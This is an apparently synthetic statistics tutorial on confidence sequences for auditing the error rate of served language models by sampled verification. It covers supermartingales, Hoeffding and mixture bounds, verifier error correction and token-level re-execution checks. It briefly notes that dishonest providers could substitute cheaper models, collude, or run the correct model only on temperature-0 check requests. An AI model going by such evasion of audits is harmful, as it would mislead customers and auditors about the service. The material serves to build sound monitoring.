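# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for the error rate of sampled verification in served language models

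## Sampled verification and why repeated looks need a different interval

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment in a stream of data. With a stated probability, usually 95%, all of the intervals contain the value being estimated. Statisticians developed the idea for experiments with no fixed end. It also suits monitoring a deployed language model, where people look at the results of quality checks as they arrive one by one.

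Verifying, or checking, whether a response is an error is costly because the operator has to re-run the request on a reference model, ask a stronger model, or pay a person to judge the answer. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) treats the source of the verdict as an oracle that is too expensive to query at every step. In its system, a cheap verifier first scores each response. The oracle then judges every response with a score in the uncertain middle range, plus a small random share of the rest. Without that random share, the system would get no information about wrong responses with high scores. Because the operator knows each response's probability of being checked, it can use the checked responses to draw inferences about the unchecked ones.

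Suppose a service answers 100,000 requests and verifies each response with probability 5%, chosen at random regardless of content, so about 5,000 responses are checked. If the true error rate is 1%, about 1,000 of the 100,000 responses are wrong, and about 50 of those are among the responses checked. An auditor who sees only the checks wants a bound on the error rate, and wants to be able to read it on any day.

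The error indicator $E_t$ equals 1 if response $t$ is an error and 0 otherwise; the auditor learns it only by verifying the response. The error rate $p_t$ is the probability that response $t$ is an error, given everything before it. In the example $p_t$ is always 0.01, though in a real service it may drift. The share of errors among the responses served will differ slightly from 1% by chance, and an auditor may prefer to bound that share instead. The verification probability $\pi_t$ is 0.05 for every response, and $\alpha$, the probability of failure that the auditor accepts, is also 0.05.

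### The ordinary interval under repeated looks

With 50 errors in 5,000 checks, the textbook 95% interval is

$$0.01 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{5000}} \approx 0.01 \pm 0.0028,$$

or 0.72% to 1.28%. The guarantee behind it is narrow. If the auditor settles on 5,000 checks before seeing any data and computes the interval once, then about 95 in 100 such audits will produce an interval that contains the true rate. The same holds for 1,000 checks, or 3,000, each taken alone. But the audits that miss at 1,000 checks are not all the same audits that miss at 3,000, and the guarantee puts no limit on the chance of a miss at one point or another.

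Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how the chance of a false rejection grows with the number of looks in clinical trials that compare two equally good treatments. He assumed a two-sided test at the 5% level, equally spaced looks and a normally distributed outcome with known variance. His figures apply to intervals too, because an interval excludes the true value exactly when the matching test rejects it.

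| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

The last row follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. Measured in standard errors, the largest deviations of the sample average from the true mean grow like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ after $n$ observations. This growth is extremely slow, but the deviation eventually exceeds 1.96, and would eventually exceed 5 as well. An auditor who keeps looking until the interval lies where she wants it will therefore succeed if she can wait long enough. Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. An honest auditor can do it too, by stopping the audit on the first day that the upper end of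 the interval falls below the contractual limit.

Repeated looks can push an interval's cumulative miss rate above its target even when the interval doesn't rely on the normal approximation behind the textbook formula. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) show this with a simulation in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. They drew 100,000 values of a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, repeated the exercise 10,000 times, and tracked the share of runs in which an interval had missed the true mean at some point so far. The intervals they compared included one based on the normal approximation and one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid at every fixed sample size without approximation. The cumulative miss rate rose above the 5% target for both, while the confidence sequences in the same comparison stayed within it.

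Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ran a smaller version aimed at deployed models. They computed lower bounds on the mean of zero-one data, with a true mean of 0.6 and an allowed failure rate of 10%. When they drew fresh data for each sample size and looked once, a normal-approximation bound and a bound built for continuous monitoring both stayed within the allowed rate. They then drew 1,000 sequences of 1,000 observations and followed each one as it grew. The failure rate of the normal-approximation bound quickly exceeded 10%, while that of the continuous-monitoring bound did not.

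The textbook formula also works poorly when errors are rare. Until the first error appears, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval is the single point 0. In the running example, an auditor who looks from the first check onward immediately sees an interval that excludes the true error rate.

The obvious repair is to make each look stricter. Pocock calculated that a trial with five planned looks should test at 1.58% each time, and one with ten at 1.06%. This works well, but the number of looks must be fixed in advance. An auditor without a schedule can instead split $\alpha$ over an endless series of looks, giving look $i$ the share $6\alpha/(\pi^2 i^2)$ (with $\pi$ here the circle constant), since these shares add up to $\alpha$. By the 5,000th look, the share has shrunk to about $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$, the multiplier has risen from 1.96 to about 6.1,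 and the interval in the example runs from 0.14% to 1.86%, if the normal approximation holds that far out in the tail. Most of that width is unnecessary, because the intervals after 4,999 and 5,000 checks rest on almost the same data and nearly always fail together, yet the correction counts their failures separately. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that the corrected bounds were looser than the one designed for continuous monitoring. When they halved the share at every look, the interval did not shrink as data came in.

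### Confidence sequences

A better method starts from a different guarantee. Write $\theta_t$ for the target at time $t$, which in the example is the constant 0.01. A $(1-\alpha)$-confidence sequence is a sequence of sets $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, usually intervals, such that

$$P(\theta_t \in C_t \text{ for all } t \geq 1) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

Ordinary intervals satisfy $P(\theta_t \in C_t) \geq 1-\alpha$ for each $t$ separately. A confidence sequence puts "for all $t$" inside the probability, so with $\alpha = 0.05$, at least 95% of audits never produce a wrong interval, however long they last. Howard and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins.

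This guarantee holds under any stopping rule. A stopping time $\tau$ is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only what the auditor has seen so far, such as "stop when the upper end drops below 2%". If the interval at $\tau$ misses the true error rate, then at least one interval in the sequence misses it, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. This argument doesn't depend on how the moment is chosen, so it also covers a moment picked afterwards from the full record, such as when a vendor quotes the most favorable interval of the year.

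Conversely, intervals that keep their coverage under every stopping rule are a confidence sequence. Ramdas (2018) proves this in one line in the lecture notes *Confidence sequences*, by taking $\tau$ to be the first time an interval misses. If coverage holds at $\tau$, the probability that any interval in the sequence misses is at most $\alpha$. Authors therefore use whichever form of the guarantee is convenient. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, states the stopping-time form for a procedure that estimates a new model's benchmark score while choosing which questions to give it.

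An interval that stays valid under repeated looks is wider than the ordinary fixed-sample interval. One construction in Howard and colleagues stays within a factor of two of the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude in time. The loss can look worse when measured as power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulated school trial in which a single test planned for 200 pupils per group detected a real effect in 52% of runs, while anytime-valid tests had detected it in only 17% to 21% of runs by that point. The ordinary interval is the better choice for an auditor who will look only once.

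### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

Nearly all confidence sequences rest on a kind of random process called a supermartingale, whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its current value. If the two are always equal, the process is a martingale. For example, a gambler's capital is a supermartingale if every game she plays is fair or favors the house. She may have lucky streaks, but no system for betting or for deciding when to leave will make her money on average.

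Now let $M_0, M_1, M_2, \ldots$ be a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero: a gambler with one unit of money and no credit. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that

$$P(M_t \geq 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \leq \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance that she ever multiplies her money by 20 is at most one in twenty, even if she plays forever.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $\tau$ be the first time the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, with $\tau = \infty$ if it never does. Choose any number of rounds $n$ and let the gambler quit at $\tau$ or at $n$, whichever comes first. Quitting early cannot make the game favourable, so her expected capital on leaving is still at most 1. In the runs where $\tau \leq n$ she leaves with at least $1/\alpha$, and in the others with at least 0. Hence

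$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\tau \leq n) \leq E\left[M_{\min(\tau,n)}\right] \leq 1,$$

which gives $P(\tau \leq n) \leq \alpha$. The bound is the same for every $n$, so it holds in the limit, and $P(\tau < \infty) \leq \alpha$.

Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a nonnegative variable can be large, gives the same $\alpha$ for a single look at time $n$. Ville's inequality gives that $\alpha$ for all looks together, whereas splitting $\alpha$ among the looks required a stricter threshold for each successive one.

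The bound is loose in practice. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated runs of 200 fair coin tosses. An ordinary test applied at five looks wrongly rejected fairness in 16.5% of runs. A test that rejects when a martingale reaches 20 did so in 3.1%, below the permitted 5%. The rate falls below 5% partly because the runs end at 200 tosses and partly because of overshoot. A process that moves in jumps usually lands above 20 when it crosses, but the proof uses only the value 20.

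### From the inequality to an interval

To use this on error rates, the auditor needs a process that is a supermartingale if the error rate is some candidate value $m$, and that tends to grow if it is not. A likelihood ratio will do. Take the candidate $m = 2\%$ and compare it with a rate of 1%. Start at 1. After each check, multiply by $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$ if the response was an error and by $0.99/0.98 \approx 1.0102$ if it was not. If the rate really is 2%, the expected multiplier is

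$$0.02 \times \frac{0.01}{0.02} + 0.98 \times \frac{0.99}{0.98} = 1,$$

so the process is a martingale, and it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. If the rate is in fact 1%, the process grows by about 0.3% per check on a logarithmic average and typically gets to 20 after some 960 checks, which is about 19,000 requests into the example. At that point the auditor can strike 2% off the list. (One can read the process as the wealth of a bettor who stakes money against the claim that the rate is 2%.)

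Doing the same for every candidate turns a family of tests into an interval. Let $M_t(m)$ be the process for candidate $m$, and keep the candidates whose process is still below the threshold:

$$C_t = \{m : M_t(m) < 1/\alpha\}.$$

This is a confidence sequence because the true rate is excluded only if its own process reaches $1/\alpha$, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most $\alpha$. The auditor runs infinitely many tests, one for each $m$, but doesn't need to correct for their number because only the test of the true value can produce a false exclusion. If the rate is constant, she may also exclude a value permanently once its process has reached the threshold, even if the process later falls below it.

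Suppose the auditor guesses before the audit that the error rate is about 1%, and compares every candidate rate with 1%. After 5,000 checks with 50 errors, the candidates not ruled out run from 0.69% to 1.38%. This range is about a quarter wider than the ordinary interval, which ran from 0.72% to 1.28%, because it remains valid even if the auditor looks after every check.

That example is favorable because the guess was right. The process for $m = 1\%$ compares 1% with itself and always stays at 1, so the interval can never exclude the guess. If the true rate were 0.8%, the interval would stop shrinking at roughly 0.63% to 1%, however many checks the auditor ran. Howard and colleagues point to the same weakness in intervals built on a single alternative. The usual remedies are to average over many alternatives or to update the comparison value from the data, as long as the auditor fixes it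 for each round before seeing that round's result.

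## Defining an error and choosing the rate to bound

Before computing any bound, an auditor has to decide what counts as an error and which rate to bound. A service can run exactly the model it advertises and still give many wrong answers, so a 1% error rate means little unless we know how each response was judged.

### Three kinds of verification

In re-execution, the auditor runs the request again on a trusted copy of the model and compares the result with what the service returned. This tests whether the service used the model and settings it claims to use. It doesn't test the quality of the answer, so a weak model passes if the service runs it as claimed. Providers do deviate, sometimes by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse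 statistics of tool use. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped servers from picking the most likely next words and went undetected for weeks.

An auditor can check whether a stronger or slower model would have given the same answer. This test suits an operator who has moved traffic to a cheaper model. The auditor needs a rule for deciding when two answers agree, because correct answers rarely share the same wording. The stronger model's mistakes also carry over into her results, and she misses any mistakes that both models make. Comparing two providers of the same model is no safer. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest providers may return different text and that colluding providers can return identical text.

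A quality judgement comes from a rule (does the quoted total match the cart?), a model acting as judge, or a person. It is closest to what customers care about, but it depends heavily on what the judge is told to look for. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded check. A language-model judge also scored the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate. A confidence sequence for the gate's failure rate would have been valid, but it would have bounded only the rate of those three kinds of failure.

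### Why honest servers fail an exact comparison

Honest servers often fail re-execution checks because the same request can produce different numbers when run again. Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in their last digits. Rounding alone doesn't make results vary, however. In a test from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits every time. The variation comes from batching, which means processing several users' requests together. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, a different batch size changes how the software splits up its sums, so the numbers behind one user's answer depend on how busy the server was.

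This usually changes nothing, because the leading token (a word or piece of a word) is ahead by more than the rounding error. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the choice can flip, and every later token depends on it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, with 512 output tokens each. The two outputs for a request commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most diverged almost completely.

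The auditor should therefore feed the server's tokens to the reference model and record which token it would have produced next at each position, rather than let it generate its own answer. A flipped token then counts as one mismatch and doesn't invalidate the comparisons after it. Replay is also faster than generation because the model can process a finished text in parallel, often with three to five times the throughput according to Karvonen and colleagues.

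Re-execution can be an exact pass-or-fail test if the server records the batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two common inference engines gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software, number format, division of work across GPUs and batch size were the same. The exception was a routine for some compressed models that adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

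The deterministic modes in current engines cannot fully replace those records. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in *Vosti* by comparing logits, the raw scores a model gives to every candidate token. On Llama 3.1 8B most configurations matched throughout, but on Gemma 3 4B all four configurations showed mismatches in every test. One test, which closely resembles an audit, generated a response token by token and then replayed it in parallel. In that test on Gemma, the vLLM engine's deterministic mode matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons with one attention routine and 192 with another. An auditor who requires identical bits may therefore also have to repeat the slow token-by-token generation.

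### How DiFR scores tokens

Without such records, the auditor needs a score that tolerates small numerical differences. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses the way many servers choose tokens. The server takes the logit $\ell_i$ of each candidate token $i$, adds random noise $g_i$ multiplied by a temperature $T$, and picks the token with the largest sum. The noise comes from a random seed, so an auditor who has the seed can reproduce it exactly. If the server returned token $y$, its score is

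$$\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_y + T g_y),$$

with all quantities computed on the reference model. The score is 0 if the reference model picks the same token, and small if rounding has flipped a near-tie. The method caps large scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set on servers known to be honest.

Under a shared seed, honest servers matched the reference on 95% to 100% of tokens, depending on the model and setup. Servers running a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight still matched on 92% or 93%, so the auditor learns very little from one token. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty server scores worse than a batch from an honest server (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The figures in parentheses include only thresholds with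 a false-alarm rate below 1%.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.999 (0.977) | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| Attention cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.922 (0.587) | 0.979 (0.718) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 (0.498) | 0.624 (0.498) | 0.769 (0.498) |

A typical response is a few hundred tokens long, so checking a single response catches the first fault well and the other two poorly. A verdict based on 10,000 tokens applies to the whole batch and does not identify which response was wrong. Detection improved when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, and even the temperature change was then detectable within a few thousand tokens. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activations and detects 4-bit compression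 from two tokens. However, the server has to send those fingerprints, and they cannot show that it chose its tokens honestly.

Defining an error also requires deciding which differences are acceptable. One widely used implementation of the Qwen model deviated from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their honest group for the main analysis, and they say the user must decide whether to accept such differences. In their test of five public Llama 3.1 8B services, two of the high scores were probably due largely to an older chat template. A high score is evidence that a configuration is different, but not necessarily worse. The auditor should list the acceptable configurations before she starts, because otherwise she could change the error rate later by changing the list.

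Token-DiFR also requires the model's weights and either a shared seed or requests at temperature 0, where there is no sampling noise to reproduce. Temperature-0 checks catch accidental errors, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Let the hit rate $h$ be the probability that the verifier flags a response that is an error, and the false-alarm rate $f$ the probability that it flags one that is not. If the true error rate is $p$, the verifier flags a share

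$$q = p\,h + (1-p)\,f$$

of the responses it checks. With $p = 1\%$, $h = 90\%$ and $f = 1\%$, this is $0.90\% + 0.99\% = 1.89\%$. The verifier looks accurate, but the observed rate is nearly twice the true one and more than half of the flags are false alarms. The bias changes sign at $p = f/(1-h+f)$, here about 9%. Above that level, missed errors outweigh false alarms and the observed rate is too low.

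Sun and colleagues' verifier wrongly rejected an honest provider on 3.49% of queries on average and accepted a smaller substitute model on fewer than 3%. (They call the first figure a false negative rate because they count an honest provider as a positive result.) With this verifier, a provider that never cheated would have a rejection rate of about 3.5%, and one that cheated on 1% of requests would have a rate of about 4.4%. Distinguishing these two takes many more checks than distinguishing a provider that always cheats from one that never does, for which 30 queries are plenty.

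False alarms do more damage than misses when errors are rare. *IMMACULATE* (2026) considers an audit that raises no false alarms and detects 1% of the cheating it checks. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, about 3,000 random checks catch it with 95% probability, as long as the provider can't tell which requests the auditor will check. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the service handles.

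Solving the formula for $p$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{h-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both describe this formula for language-model judges. If $h$ and $f$ are known and $h > f$, the formula also converts an upper limit $U$ on the observed rate into an upper limit $(U-f)/(h-f)$ on the error rate, which holds at every moment if the first limit does. With $U = 2.5\%$ and the rates above, the error rate is at most about 1.7%. The formula is linear in $p$, so it also converts averages, as long as $h$ and $f$ stay the same.

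In practice the auditor has to estimate $h$ and $f$ from a calibration set, a collection of responses whose true status she knows. The corrected limit falls as either rate rises (for $f < U < h$), so a safe version uses the lower confidence limits of both:

$$p \leq \frac{U - f_L}{h_L - f_L}.$$

Suppose the verifier flagged 450 of 500 known errors and 20 of 2,000 known correct responses. The 99% lower limits are then about 86% for $h$ and 0.55% for $f$. If the auditor allows a 3% chance of failure for $U$ and 1% for each of the other two limits, the total is 5%, and the error rate is at most about 2.3%. Checking more live responses would lower $U$ towards 1.89%, but the corrected limit would still not fall below about 1.6%. To go lower, she needs more calibration data. (If the calibration set grows during the audit and she keeps updating $h_L$ and $f_L$, they must come from confidence sequences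 as well.)

Nearly all of the increase from 1.7% to 2.3% comes from the uncertainty in $f$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that explains this. In the terms used here, the formula multiplies the variance of the estimated false-alarm rate by $(1-p)^2$ and that of the estimated hit rate by $p^2$, a ratio of almost 10,000 to 1 at $p = 1\%$. When errors are rare, extra calibration labels should therefore go mainly to correct responses. The paper's interval assumes a single look at a fixed sample size, so an auditor who looks continually cannot use it unmodified.

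No correction can produce a reliable error-rate estimate from a verifier that barely separates errors from correct responses. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable as $h - f$ approaches zero, and its interval can widen sharply. The ordering agent's gate is the extreme case because it flagged nothing, whether or not a conversation had a defect. Its observed flag rate of zero is therefore compatible with any error rate.

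The correction also assumes that $h$ and $f$ are the same in live traffic as in the calibration set. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger calibration sample would narrow its corrected interval but not remove this assumption. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The calibration pairs all involved AI reviews, but the paper also applied the correction to pairs of human reviews, an extension it calls plausible but untested. In a served model, the assumption is usually more likely to fail for the hit rate, because the verifier may rarely catch a new kind of error. The most direct safeguard is to have a person re-judge a random share of the live checks.

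The auditor can also avoid the correction by defining an error as "a response that this verifier flags". The bound is then exact, but it applies to the rate of flagged responses rather than the rate of incorrect ones.

### Five rates an auditor might bound

Suppose a service has an error rate of 0.5% for its first 90,000 responses, and a faulty update then raises the rate to 5.5% for the next 10,000. After these 100,000 responses, the five rates that people commonly mean by "error rate" differ widely.

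| Target | Definition | Whose question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | $p$, if $p_1 = p_2 = \dots = p$ | Operator testing a frozen model on a fixed mix of requests: how often does this version fail? | does not exist |
| Running average rate | $(p_1 + \dots + p_t)/t$ | Operator or auditor reviewing a period: how reliable was the service? | 1.0% |
| Realised error rate | $(E_1 + \dots + E_t)/t$ | Customer: what share of the responses I paid for were wrong? | about 1.0% |
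| Current rate | $p_t$ | Engineer on call: is something broken now? | 5.5% |
| Future rate | average of $p_{t+1}, \dots, p_{t+n}$ | Customer renewing a contract, or auditor issuing a certificate: what should we expect? | 5.5% if the update stays, 0.5% if the operator reverses it |

The service meets a contract that allows 2% errors over the whole period, although it is now failing at almost three times that rate. An auditor who reports only the 1% error rate for the whole period hides the current rate, which calls for action. The usual confidence sequences don't bound the current error rate once it drifts.

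If each response has a 1% chance of being wrong, the realised error rate over 100,000 responses typically differs from the running average of the error probabilities by about 0.03 percentage points, which is too small to matter. A customer with 1,000 responses would expect 10 errors but could easily see 5 or 15. If the contract promises a refund for wrong responses, the realised rate is the relevant one. The running average is fairer for judging whether the provider runs a sound service. Verifying every response would reveal the realised rate exactly, but the underlying probabilities would still be uncertain.

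Bounding the future error rate requires an assumption as well as data, because checks of past responses cannot rule out a later update that makes the model worse. An auditor can make the assumption explicit by limiting the certificate to one model version and one type of traffic, so that it expires when either changes.

### Tokens, responses or conversations

The unit matters because the same fault produces very different error rates per token and per response. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the server choose a token at random from a short list 1% of the time. The rate is 1% per token, but about 95% of 300-token responses would contain at least one such choice. For most purposes the response is the natural unit, because it is what the customer receives and what the auditor can select for checking.

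Some errors are visible only when several responses are read together. In one test of the ordering agent, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation looks fine on its own and is wrong only because of what is in the cart. Where such errors matter, the unit should be the conversation. Auditors should also avoid mixing units. Zhang and colleagues report recall over recurring patterns, individual defects and whole conversations, and decline to merge the figures into one number.

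Errors that cluster within conversations also reduce the information in a sample. Suppose every conversation has ten responses, all wrong in 1% of conversations and all correct in the rest. An auditor who verifies 500 whole conversations checks 5,000 responses but has only 500 independent observations. The correct standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.14 from the textbook formula, and the ordinary 95% interval around 1% widens from 0.72%–1.28% to 0.13%–1.87%. If she instead selects each response independently with probability 5%, far fewer checks share a conversation, and the standard error is only about 20% above the textbook value.

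A confidence sequence built for a constant error rate assumes that the chance of an error is the same whatever came before. That assumption fails in this example, because a first wrong response makes the next nine certain to be wrong. The running average rate is still well defined, but it rises and falls with the number of bad conversations that happen to occur, so it stays close to the realised rate.

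The simplest remedy is to treat each conversation as one observation and record the share of its responses that were errors, a number between 0 and 1. The average of these shares is a rate per conversation. If conversations differ in length, a few very long conversations with a high share of errors will count for less than they would in a rate per response. For a fixed sample, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles clustering and verifier error together. It resamples whole papers with all their comment pairs 10,000 times, and each time it redraws the verifier's two rates and applies the correction.

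## Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein confidence sequences

Suppose the auditor samples uniformly, so every response is equally likely to be checked. Let $\hat p_t$ be the share of errors among the first $t$ checks. After 10,000 checks she has found 100 errors, so $\hat p_t$ is 1%. She wants an upper limit on the error rate, updated after each check, that has a 95% probability of holding at all times simultaneously ($\alpha = 0.05$).

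Every bound in this section has the form $\hat p_t$ plus a margin. The standard margin for a single look is $1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99/10{,}000}$, or 0.16 percentage points, but it relies on the normal approximation and fails under repeated looks. The bounds below use no approximation and require only that each observation lies between 0 and 1, so they also work for the share of errors in a conversation. If the error rate varies, they bound its running average over the checked responses.

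### A budget for every check

Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 says that for any fixed number of checks $n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$P(p \geq \hat p_n + \varepsilon) \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\alpha$ gives the margin $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, which is 1.22 percentage points at 10,000 checks. This is more than seven times the textbook margin, and both margins are valid for only one look.

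To cover every look, the auditor can split $\alpha$ as before and give look $n$ the share $6\alpha/(\pi^2n^2)$ ($\pi$ is again the circle constant). Statisticians call this a union bound. The margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\alpha}}.$$

At 10,000 checks, the share is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ and the margin is 3.3 percentage points. If the service made errors on 1% of the checked responses, the upper limit is 4.3%.

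Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use this bound in a system that decides when to roll back or retrain a deployed model. At each time step, the system samples labels from a recent window of traffic and computes an upper limit on the error rate in that window. The budget has to cover every time step and every sample size, so they split it across both. With 100 labels at time step 1,000 and an overall budget of 5%, the margin is about 37 percentage points, compared with 12 for a single look. They also give a correction for sampling $n$ responses without replacement from a fixed batch of $N$, which multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{1-(n-1)/N}$. For an auditor who has checked 5% of the batch, this narrows the margin by only about 2.5%.

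### One process and its straight line

A supermartingale avoids the union bound's double counting of looks that share nearly all their data. Let

$$D_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(p_i - E_i)$$

be the number of errors by which the sample has fallen short of expectation. A large $D_t$ means that the auditor has been lucky and that $\hat p_t$ is too low. For a fixed $\lambda > 0$, consider

$$M_t(\lambda) = \exp\left(\lambda D_t - \frac{\lambda^2 t}{8}\right).$$

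The second term comes from a lemma of Hoeffding's: if a variable has mean zero and its values lie in an interval of length 1, then the expected value of $e^{\lambda X}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Each check therefore multiplies $M_t(\lambda)$ by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, which makes it a supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, it stays below $1/\alpha$ forever with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

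$$D_t < \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda t}{8} \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The right side is a straight line in $t$. Dividing by $t$ turns it into a margin for the error rate:

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\lambda t} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

The auditor must choose $\lambda$ before she sees the data. If she expects to read the result at about $m$ checks, the best choice is $\lambda = \sqrt{8\log(1/\alpha)/m}$, which makes the two terms equal at $t = m$. For $m = 10{,}000$, $\lambda$ is 0.049 and the margin at 10,000 checks is 1.22 points. This is the same as Hoeffding's margin for a single look, even though the bound here is also valid at all other times.

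Those other margins are too wide. With the same $\lambda$, the margin at 1,000 checks is 6.7 points, whereas a line aimed at 1,000 would give 3.9. At 100,000 checks it is 0.67 points instead of 0.39. However long the audit runs, the margin never falls below $\lambda/8$, here 0.61 points. A smaller $\lambda$ lowers this floor but widens the early margins. In general, a line used at $c$ times its intended sample size, or at $1/c$ of it, gives a margin that is too wide by a factor of $(\sqrt{c}+1/\sqrt{c})/2$. This factor is 1.74 for $c = 10$ and about 5 for $c = 100$, but only 1.015 for $c = \sqrt{2}$.

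### Stitching lines together

Because a line is only slightly too wide near its target, the auditor can use a different line for each stretch of time. Howard and colleagues divide time into epochs that grow geometrically. With a growth factor of 2, epoch $k$ runs from $2^k$ to just before $2^{k+1}$ checks, and they aim its line at the geometric middle, $2^{k+1/2}$. Both ends of the epoch are a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ from the target, so the line is at most 1.5% too wide in that epoch.

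The auditor still has to divide the budget, but now over epochs instead of single checks. One choice gives epoch $k$ the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{3.11\,(k+1)^{1.4}}.$$

The constant comes from the sum of $(k+1)^{-1.4}$ over $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, which is slightly less than 3.11. Check 10,000 falls in epoch 13, which runs from 8,192 to 16,383 checks and has a budget of about 0.04%. That is more than a million times the budget for look 10,000 alone under the union bound.

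Within epoch $k$, the number $k+1$ is at most $\log_2(2t)$. Substituting this turns the chain of lines into one smooth formula for the margin:

$$1.016\sqrt{\frac{1.4\log\log_2(2t)+\log(3.11/\alpha)}{2t}}.$$

At 10,000 checks this is 2.0 points. The double logarithm hardly grows, so the margin shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

The growth factor and the exponent 1.4 are both compromises. Longer epochs require fewer shares of the error budget, but each line strays further from its target. A larger exponent uses more of the budget early, which helps short audits and hurts long ones. With 1.4, more than a quarter of the budget remains at check 8,192. Statisticians have long used geometric epochs to prove the law of the iterated logarithm. Howard and colleagues say their version is tighter than earlier ones partly because some of those used flat boundaries within each epoch or aimed each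 line at the start of its epoch.

### Averaging over $\lambda$

Stitching still requires a union bound, which widens the confidence sequence. The method of mixtures avoids the union bound by averaging the processes $M_t(\lambda)$ over many values of $\lambda$. An average of supermartingales is also a supermartingale, just as a gambler who splits her money among several unfavorable games still has no advantage. Ville's inequality can therefore be applied once, to the average.

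If the weights follow a normal distribution, the average has a closed form. For an upper limit only positive values of $\lambda$ matter, so take the right half of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $4/r$. In the notation used here, a slightly simplified version of the resulting margin is

$$\frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\frac{t+r}{2}\,\log\left(1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}\sqrt{1+\frac{t}{r}}\right)}.$$

The constant $r$ determines the number of checks at which the bound is tightest. To optimize the bound for $m$ checks with $\alpha = 0.05$, the auditor sets $r \approx m/6.6$. With $m = 10{,}000$, the margin after 10,000 checks is 1.39 percentage points, only 14% more than Hoeffding's margin for a single look at the data.

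If she is unsure how long the audit will run, she should aim the mixture at a smaller number of checks. A mixture aimed at 1,000 checks has a margin of 1.50 points at 10,000, which is 8% wider than the best. Aiming too late widens the margin more. A mixture aimed at 10,000 checks has a margin of 5.7 points at 1,000, about 30% wider than the 4.4 points for a mixture aimed at 1,000.

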